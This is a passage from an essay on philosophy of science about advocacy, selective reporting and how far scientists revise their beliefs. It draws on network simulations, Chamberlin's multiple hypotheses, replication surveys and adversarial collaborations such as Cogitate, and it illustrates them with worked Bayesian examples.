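Rosenstock and colleagues say the bandit models show what could happen in real communities. Such a model can be a counterexample to the claim that a group always does better when its members share more, or when none of them resists evidence. It can also show which conditions matter, but not how often real fields meet them. Rosenstock and colleagues think their results should make people somewhat less confident that sparse communication often helps real scientists, though they note that two experiments with human subjects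 found some evidence of a similar effect.

One of these conditions is that everyone wants the same thing. Michelini and Osorio (2025), in *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?*, simulated researchers who use different standards to score the same approach, which is modeled as a list of either-or design choices. They measured a group's success by how satisfied its members were with the approaches they ended up using. The groups did best when everyone constantly shared every approach they had tried, including the ones they thought were poor, because an approach that is useless to one person may suit another. In their historical example, the chemist Justus von Liebig wanted a model of photosynthesis that would help farmers grow more food, while Adolf Baeyer wanted to explain the role of formaldehyde. Neither had much reason to copy the other's conclusions, so there was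 less danger of everybody settling on the same mistake.

The bandit models also assume that researchers get evidence about a method only by using it. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) drop this assumption in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* The researchers in their model compare the theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston with the theory that it takes up oxygen. Each researcher has a credence in each theory and separate beliefs about what to expect if that theory is true. New observations arrive whichever theory the researcher favours.

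In one experiment, 16 researchers observed for 80 rounds that things lost mass when they burned, and after that observed that they gained mass. The researchers first came to favour phlogiston, then became uncertain, and then switched to oxygen. In another experiment, half the researchers saw only evidence about gas and half saw only evidence about mass. When they told each other only what they expected under each theory, those who saw the gas evidence came to favour phlogiston. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both halves came to favour oxygen. Nobody had to be stubborn to keep the oxygen theory available, because every researcher had it in mind from the start and the evidence for it kept coming.

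Whether a field needs persistent people therefore depends partly on where its evidence comes from. Astronomers who trusted Newton's theory still saw that Mercury's orbit did not fit it, but doctors who prescribed only antacids could not see what antibiotics would have done for the same patients. The mouse laboratory is more like the doctors. If every laboratory drops the parasite explanation, nobody will dissect the right tissues, and researchers will not learn what they missed from mice that die in other experiments.

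## Advocacy, evidence-weighing and how far scientists change their minds

The stubborn researchers in those simulations tested the method they preferred, but they honestly shared every count they got. Real researchers also decide which experiments to run, which results to publish and which analysis to report, and a researcher who wants a particular answer can make all these decisions with that answer in mind. A researcher who does this is acting as an advocate, choosing a conclusion and then gathering evidence for it, rather than weighing the evidence before drawing a conclusion.

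### The clever arguer

In *The Bottom Line*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagined an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Certain signs, such as a blue stamp, make a box more likely to be the one with the diamond. The owners bid for the services of a "clever arguer", and the owner of box B wins. The arguer writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with every sign that favours B and leaves out the rest. A curious person instead lists the signs for both boxes, does the calculation, and writes at the bottom that B has an 85 per cent chance of containing the diamond. Her conclusion depends on the signs, while the arguer's depends only on which owner paid more, whatever he writes above it.

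The signs the arguer lists may still be real, so a listener can learn something from them. How much she learns depends on what she knows about the signs he left out. Suppose there are ten signs, and each independently points to the right box with a probability of 0.6. Each sign that favours B then multiplies the odds on B by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If he lists four and she takes them at face value, she puts the odds on B at 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1. But if she knows that there are ten signs and that he would have listed every one that favoured B, she can infer that the other six favour A, which makes the odds 2.25 to 1 on A.

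Yudkowsky meant the story as a warning about one's own reasoning. A driver whose brakes squeal may look for reasons to think the car is fine because he does not want to pay for new brakes. However good his reasons sound, his safety depends on the rule he is really following, never to repair anything expensive. Yudkowsky added that people should not use the story to dismiss their opponents, since even a paid arguer may be right that the sun is shining.

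*Against the Bottom Line*, a reply to the post, points out that every conclusion comes from some process, whether physics or a Ouija board, and that the quality of the process is what matters. A commenter on *The Bottom Line* observed that people can write their conclusions in pencil and revise them. If the evidence supports a figure of 45 per cent, someone who starts with a biased guess of 65 and moves halfway towards 45 each time she considers the evidence, first to 55, will end up close to 45. So starting with a conclusion does lasting harm only if the evidence can't move it.

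### One significant result out of twenty

Advocacy can weaken evidence even when every published figure is accurate. Suppose Marta hopes to show that a drug improves the memory of mice. Her test has a 5 per cent chance of giving a significant result if the drug does nothing, and an 80 per cent chance if it works. If she runs one study and gets a significant result, that result is 0.8/0.05, or 16, times as probable if the drug works as if it does not, so it multiplies the odds that the drug works by 16.

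Now suppose she runs 20 independent studies, publishes a significant one and never mentions the others. If the drug works, she is almost certain to get at least one significant result, because the probability that all 20 miss significance is 0.2²⁰. If the drug does nothing, the probability is 0.64, the same as when Joost measured 20 outcomes of a useless drug. A reader who knows what she did learns only that at least one of the 20 studies was significant, which multiplies the odds that the drug works by 1/0.64, or about 1.6.

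| Studies Marta ran | Factor by which one published success multiplies the odds | Credence that the drug works, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 9.8 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 1.6 | 0.61 |

A reader who has never heard of the other studies will use the first row, but would learn far more from Marta's own notes. If exactly one of her 20 studies succeeded, the full record favours "no effect" over an effect of the size she was looking for by about 450 billion to one, because an effect of that size would have produced about 16 successes.

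If researchers selected results on this scale, many published findings would fail when repeated. Suppose half of the effects that researchers look for are real, and they publish the best result from 20 studies on each. Then 61 per cent of the published findings are real, and about 51 per cent would succeed in a replication that uses the same test, compared with about 76 per cent if there were one study for each finding. *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in *Nature* that found a success rate of about half in economics, education, sociology and several other fields. This does not show that researchers were hiding 19 studies out of 20, because weak tests, or a habit of testing unlikely ideas, could produce the same rate without any advocacy.

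An advocate can look for a favourable result by analysing one study in 20 ways instead of running 20 studies. *Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies* (Sarafoglou, Hoogeveen and colleagues, 2024) discusses projects in which several teams analyse the same data. Defensible choices have often led to different results, and sometimes to significant effects in opposite directions. In a 2018 project, 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found a significant effect and nine did not, and the analysts' prior beliefs did little to explain the difference. These teams were trying to weigh the evidence, but an advocate with the same data could have chosen whichever of the 29 analyses suited her.

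The psychologist Daniel Kahneman said in his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration* that bias also enters when theorists design experiments, because they pick ones they expect to support their view. Preregistration does not prevent this, because Marta can still preregister a prediction that the appetite explanation also makes.

### Chamberlin's family of hypotheses

People can become advocates without noticing. The American geologist Thomas Chamberlin blamed this on "parental affection" in *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses*, a lecture that *Science* printed in 1890. In his account, a researcher who has thought of a satisfactory explanation begins to love it as his child. He lingers over the facts that fit, neglects those that don't, and presses the theory and the facts to fit each other. A hasty explanation becomes a tentative theory, then an adopted one, and finally a "ruling theory"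 that controls what he looks for.

Chamberlin thought that holding a theory provisionally gave little protection, because the researcher may be "lovingly tentative" about it rather than impartially so. He may also mistake slowness for caution, when what counts is whether he has looked at all sides. This is a problem for the view that a credence below 1 is enough to keep a scientist honest. Joost could arrive at a credence of 0.9 by counting the favourable evidence more carefully than the unfavourable evidence.

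As a remedy, Chamberlin proposed that researchers develop every reasonable explanation from the start, so that, like the parent of a whole family, they have no favourite. He thought this would also make them better at finding combined causes. In his day, geologists argued over whether rivers, glaciers or a sagging of the earth's crust had made the basins of the Great Lakes. Chamberlin thought all three had contributed and that the problem was to measure each one's share.

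Both of the mouse laboratory's explanations could be partly true, although it has so far assumed that exactly one is correct. Suppose undrugged mice live 100 weeks on normal rations and 106 on small ones, while drugged mice, which eat the same small rations, live 110. If the effects add up, eating less accounts for six of the ten extra weeks and something else about the drug accounts for the other four. An advocate for either explanation could claim that these figures prove their side right.

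Chamberlin admitted that his method had drawbacks. A person who follows several lines of thought at once has trouble putting them into words, and students would rather hear that glaciers scooped out the lakes than estimate how much each of three causes contributed. That may be one reason advocacy survives in scientific papers, which are easier to write and read if they argue for one thing. *Revisiting Chamberlin* (Elliott and Brook 2007) connects his idea to a current dispute among statisticians over whether to test one hypothesis against "no effect" or compare several models.

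The biophysicist John Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, turned Chamberlin's advice into a routine:

1. Think of several hypotheses.
2. Design an experiment whose possible results would each exclude at least one of them.
3. Carry it out so that the result is clear.
4. Start again with the hypotheses that remain.

If each experiment rules out half of the remaining hypotheses, three experiments are enough to choose among eight, while testing them one at a time may take seven. Platt thought this routine was the main reason molecular biology was advancing so fast. He described the blackboards of Francis Crick and Sydney Brenner in Cambridge, which had the newest result at the top, two or three possible explanations below it, and then experiments that could decide between them.

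Platt also thought the routine made refutation easier to bear. Disproving a scientist's only theory means defeating the scientist, but nobody has to lose if everyone has several theories. He recommended spending half an hour a day writing out the alternatives, and silently asking of any theory, including one's own, what experiment could disprove it.

O'Donohue and Buchanan (2001), in *The Weakness of Strong Inference*, object that Platt never showed that successful sciences use his method more than other sciences do, and that better histories of some of his examples do not support him. They also argue that nobody can list every possible hypothesis, and that crucial experiments are inconclusive because of the Duhem problem. The objection about listing hypotheses is serious, because if Joost rules out appetite and concludes that the drug slows ageing, he is assuming that nobody has overlooked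 the gut parasite. But a researcher who compares three explanations is less likely to overlook one than a researcher who defends a single explanation, so the objection is a stronger reason to doubt Platt's confidence in his method than to reject his advice.

### Setting advocates against each other

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think people evolved to reason as advocates. Peters sets out their theory in *Illegitimate Values, Confirmation Bias, and Mandevillian Cognition in Science*. On this view, reasoning helped our ancestors persuade others and resist bad arguments. People therefore look mainly for points in favour of their own side and save effort by letting opponents find the flaws. They should also judge other people's arguments better than their own.

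In 2016, Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues tested whether people judge other people's arguments more critically than their own. Participants gave arguments for their answers to reasoning problems and then assessed arguments by other people. In some trials, the experimenters presented participants' own arguments as someone else's. About half of the participants did not notice. More than half of these participants rejected the arguments, and they were more likely to reject invalid ones. This suggests that people may readily see flaws in other people's arguments that they miss in their own.

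Peters argues that bias can make a group of scientists more reliable. He imagines five scientists who have four weeks to find the best of five explanations for the origin of life. In one arrangement, each assesses all five impartially. In the other, each has a favourite, gathers support for it and attacks the rest, and the group chooses the explanation that best survives the criticism. Peters thinks the biased group will explore the explanations more deeply, because a scientist who cares about a view will question background assumptions before abandoning it.

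However, five people working for four weeks can give each of the five explanations four person-weeks in either arrangement. Any advantage of the biased group must therefore come from specialising, working harder, or criticising each other more sharply. A group could specialise without bias by drawing lots for the explanations. Peters replies that people work better from conviction than for outside rewards, and he cites psychological studies in which rewards reduced people's interest in a task. That is some reason to prefer real believers, though a scientist who is assigned an explanation by lot may also find it interesting.

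Peters limits his argument to groups of scientists who hold different views, criticise one another, and have roughly equal power and resources. Some members may refuse ever to give up their favourite view, provided they improve it in response to objections, but most must be willing to change their minds. He accepts that these conditions often fail, for instance when drug or fossil-fuel companies can pay for far more research than their critics and suppress unwelcome results.

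The opponents must also be able to see the same evidence. In the auction, the owner of box A could hire an arguer to list the six signs that the first arguer left out. The listener would then know all ten, even though neither arguer was trying to be fair. But only Marta can list the failed studies in her drawer. Suppose an opponent runs one study of the drug's effect on memory, finds nothing and reports it. A failure is 0.2/0.95, or 0.21, times as probable if the drug works as if it does not. A judge who hears both sides but does not know about the drawer multiplies 16 by 0.21 and still favours the drug by 3.4 to 1. If she knew how Marta had chosen her study, she would multiply 1.6 by 0.21 and favour "no effect" by about 3 to 1.

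*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tests whether hearing both sides helps people who already have strong opinions. The researchers asked people with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs to judge factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Some heard two AI advisers argue for opposite answers, and others consulted a single adviser. Those who heard the debate judged more accurately, and their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right. Unlike these participants, scientists in a dispute are often advocates as well as judges.

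### Unwelcome evidence

In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published an experiment on how people with strong opinions judge evidence. They recruited 48 students, half of whom supported capital punishment and half of whom opposed it. Every student read about two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. The students thought the study that agreed with them was better and found fault with the other's methods. After reading the same mixed evidence, both sides said they held their original view more strongly than before.

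The finding that people judge studies more favourably when the results suit their views has held up better than the finding that the two sides move apart. When Arthur Miller and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1993, some people reported that their views had become more extreme, but comparing their answers before and after showed little sign of it. In three large survey experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment, published in 2020, Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock found that people on both sides moved, on average, in the direction of the evidence they saw. Lord and Lepper also found in 1984, with Elizabeth Preston, that telling people to be fair did not make their judgements less biased, but it helped to ask them whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had been the opposite.

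Scientists also judge studies by their results. In 1977 Michael Mahoney sent 75 journal reviewers versions of a manuscript that described the same procedure but reported different results. Reviewers rated the methods more highly when the results agreed with their views.

This is less damning than it sounds, because a surprising result really is some evidence that a study went wrong. Suppose Joost has a credence of 0.9 in the drug explanation and Nkechi 0.1. A new laboratory, which they know little about, reports a result against the drug. Both think there is a 0.8 chance that the laboratory is competent, in which case it always gets the right answer. If it is incompetent, its answer is no better than a coin toss. Bayes' rule gives these figures:

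| | Drug explanation, before | Drug explanation, after | Laboratory is competent, before | Laboratory is competent, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joost | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.44 |
| Nkechi | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.88 |

They now disagree about the laboratory, and each rates it more highly the more its result agrees with what he or she already believed. But neither has done anything wrong, and they now disagree less about the drug. So Mahoney's reviewers may have been partly reasonable. Joost would be much harder to defend if he had become more confident in the drug explanation after hearing the report.

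### How far psychologists moved after replications

Psychologists have often failed to replicate one another's findings, so they have had many occasions to revise their beliefs. McDiarmid (2021), in *Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, surveyed 1,096 psychologists about real findings before and after other laboratories retested them on a large scale. Each participant read summaries of up to three original studies, estimated the size of each effect, and gave the probability that it was more than trivial. They answered again 12 to 18 months later, after reading the replication results.

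McDiarmid used each person's first answers to calculate what a Bayesian who trusted the replication would conclude. These are the average probabilities:

| | Before the replication | After the replication | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence against the effect | 63% | 28% | 5% |
| Evidence for the effect | 68% | 80% | 97% |

The psychologists changed their beliefs substantially and in the right direction, but by less than the model. They moved about three-fifths as far as the model when the evidence was against an effect, and two-fifths as far when it was in favour. Even participants who gave a replication the best possible ratings for quality and similarity to the original ended at 17 per cent on average, compared with the model's 4 per cent.

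The model assumes that people trust the replication completely, but they need not. Suppose a psychologist sees a negative result and thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that something made the replication worthless. Her credence in the effect should then be 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 63, or about 28 per cent, which is the average answer the participants gave. Forty per cent seems high for large, preregistered studies, but the calculation shows that the gap between the psychologists' answers and the model's reflects distrust of replications as well as any reluctance to change their minds.

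McDiarmid found little sign that people were protecting their beliefs. One group rated the replications' methods before learning the results, and those who had believed most strongly in an effect did not clearly turn against the methods afterwards. This group also predicted how much they would change their beliefs in response to various results, and they changed them at least as much as they had predicted. People who hoped a finding would hold up gave only slightly higher final probabilities than others who started with the same credence. People who rated themselves as more intellectually humble changed their beliefs slightly more in the right direction.

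Participants who considered themselves experts on confirmation bias changed their views no more than the others did. Replication Index's *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (2026) similarly argues that social psychologists have documented confirmation bias thoroughly but often failed to overcome it in their own work.

### Working with an opponent

Most of McDiarmid's participants were judging other people's findings, but Kahneman described a case in which he had to judge his own theory. He and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, once disagreed about the role of attention in an effect they were studying, and they agreed to settle it with experiments. Kahneman would design one that he thought her theory could not explain, and she would accept it as a fair test. When the result came out as he expected, she would find a clever way within minutes to reconcile it with her theory. He did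 the same when she designed a test of his. Kahneman joked that an unwelcome result adds 15 points to a person's IQ. Neither of them changed their mind, and he thought that people in general hardly ever do so about anything that matters.

He thought this happened because, before the experiment, a theorist reasons forwards from her theory and sees no way to reach the unwelcome result. Afterwards, she can reason backwards from the result and look for a small change to the theory that would allow it. This is a weakness in the practice of stating in advance what would refute you, because people may sincerely name a test and later decide, just as sincerely, that it was not a good one.

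Kahneman also gave himself as an example. His book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* included a chapter on behavioural priming, the idea that subtle cues change how people act. In one famous study, people prompted to think about old age walked more slowly. After replications failed, he publicly retracted the chapter, but he could not think of any important opinion he had changed as a result. "The evidence is gone, but the beliefs are still standing," he said. Keeping those beliefs is reasonable only if they never depended much on the priming studies, but he had once thought the studies were important to his view. Joost, by contrast, went back to the credence he had before the telephone call when he learned that he had misunderstood it.

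Kahneman promoted adversarial collaboration. According to *Bioethics and the value of disagreement*, the opponents first identify exactly where they disagree and what evidence would settle the matter, then gather the evidence together and publish it jointly, whichever side it favours. Kahneman's own protocol required participants to accept in advance that the first study would be inconclusive, and let each side propose another experiment after seeing the results. This put to use the extra 15 IQ points he joked that people gain when explaining away results they dislike. In his collaborations, both sides usually turned out to have made wrong predictions. He came to see this as a good outcome, because each side pushes for experiments that might embarrass the other and that neither would have run alone.

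For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 scholars from 18 adversarial collaborations, and 29 scholars from 13 of these projects answered a survey or gave an interview. Asked whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, about 34 per cent reported a change, 24 per cent reported none, and 41 per cent gave a more complicated answer. Some of this last group said, for example, that they now knew when each side's theory held, and one participant said that people just open their minds a little wider.

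No participant said that the results favoured the opponent's view over their own, and five complained that their opponent had not moved far enough. If one side had been clearly right in each project, about half of the participants should have lost. Isch and colleagues suggest that the projects may rarely produce clear winners, since one arbiter thought that both sides had usually exaggerated beforehand. But the pattern would also appear if losers did not see that they had lost, or did not reply to the survey. The sample also leaves out people who gave up, because everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a project. Participants described their changes of mind from memory, and it would be better to record their beliefs before and after, as Sarafoglou and colleagues recommend for teams that analyse the same data.

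The most ambitious adversarial collaboration so far, Cogitate, took seven years and tested two theories of consciousness. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's power to affect itself, and its supporters look for it towards the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the frontal areas playing a large part. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions and helped to preregister them. The researchers then showed images to 256 people for varying lengths of time and measured their brain activity with three techniques.

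Areas at the back of the brain responded for as long as an image was visible, as integrated information theory predicted. But these areas did not stay synchronised with one another, which counts against the theory's claim that connections within the network produce consciousness. The researchers also found some information about the images in frontal areas, as workspace theory predicted. But they mostly did not find the burst of frontal activity that the theory's supporters had expected when an image disappeared.

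The leading supporters neither disowned the study nor gave up their theories. ARC-COGITATE lists Giulio Tononi, Melanie Boly and Christof Koch as the proponents of integrated information theory and Stanislas Dehaene as the proponent of workspace theory. All four approved the paper, which states that the results seriously challenge both theories. In their comments in the paper, Tononi's side stressed the evidence that the back of the brain was enough for conscious perception, while Dehaene stressed the frontal response when an image appeared and suggested why the later burst might be missing.

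Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025) makes the fair point that the experiment tested ideas about how the brain might implement each theory, not the theories' core claims, so it would have been unreasonable to expect anyone to give up their theory. Koch did concede a bet when the project announced its first results in 2023. In 1998 he had bet the philosopher David Chalmers some wine that scientists would locate consciousness in the brain within 25 years, and he paid up. The bet had a deadline, and he could lose it without giving up any theory. Kahneman, who advised the project, thought that adversarial collaborations could be worthwhile even if the adversaries never changed their minds, because other scientists might.

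In a smaller project, the scientists' views shifted more. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026), addressed a dispute about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. The two camps disagreed about whether people overestimate it more when the faces belong to a minority in their own community. Language models sorted the camps' claims and drafted some experiments, which the researchers refined into two preregistered studies. People did overestimate more when the faces belonged to a local minority, and the two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged.

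This is better evidence than interview recollections because the researchers compared the camps' stated confidence. But it is one project on a narrow question with a measurable answer. Mellers and colleagues did not compare their method with a collaboration without AI, so the convergence may be due more to the question than to the software.

### After a star's death

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die, not because they are convinced. In 2019 the economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died mid-career. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field, and people who had never worked with the scientist published more. The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

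This suggests that a dominant figure can keep others out of a field, perhaps without trying to. But the study counted who published in a field, not what anyone believed. The newcomers may have held the same views all along and seen an opportunity. The study also doesn't show that the dominant figure was stubborn, since people might also avoid competing with someone who is open-minded and very good.

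In 1978, David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond came closer to testing Planck's remark by looking at when British scientists accepted evolution after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Older scientists were somewhat slower to accept it, but age explained less than a tenth of the variation.
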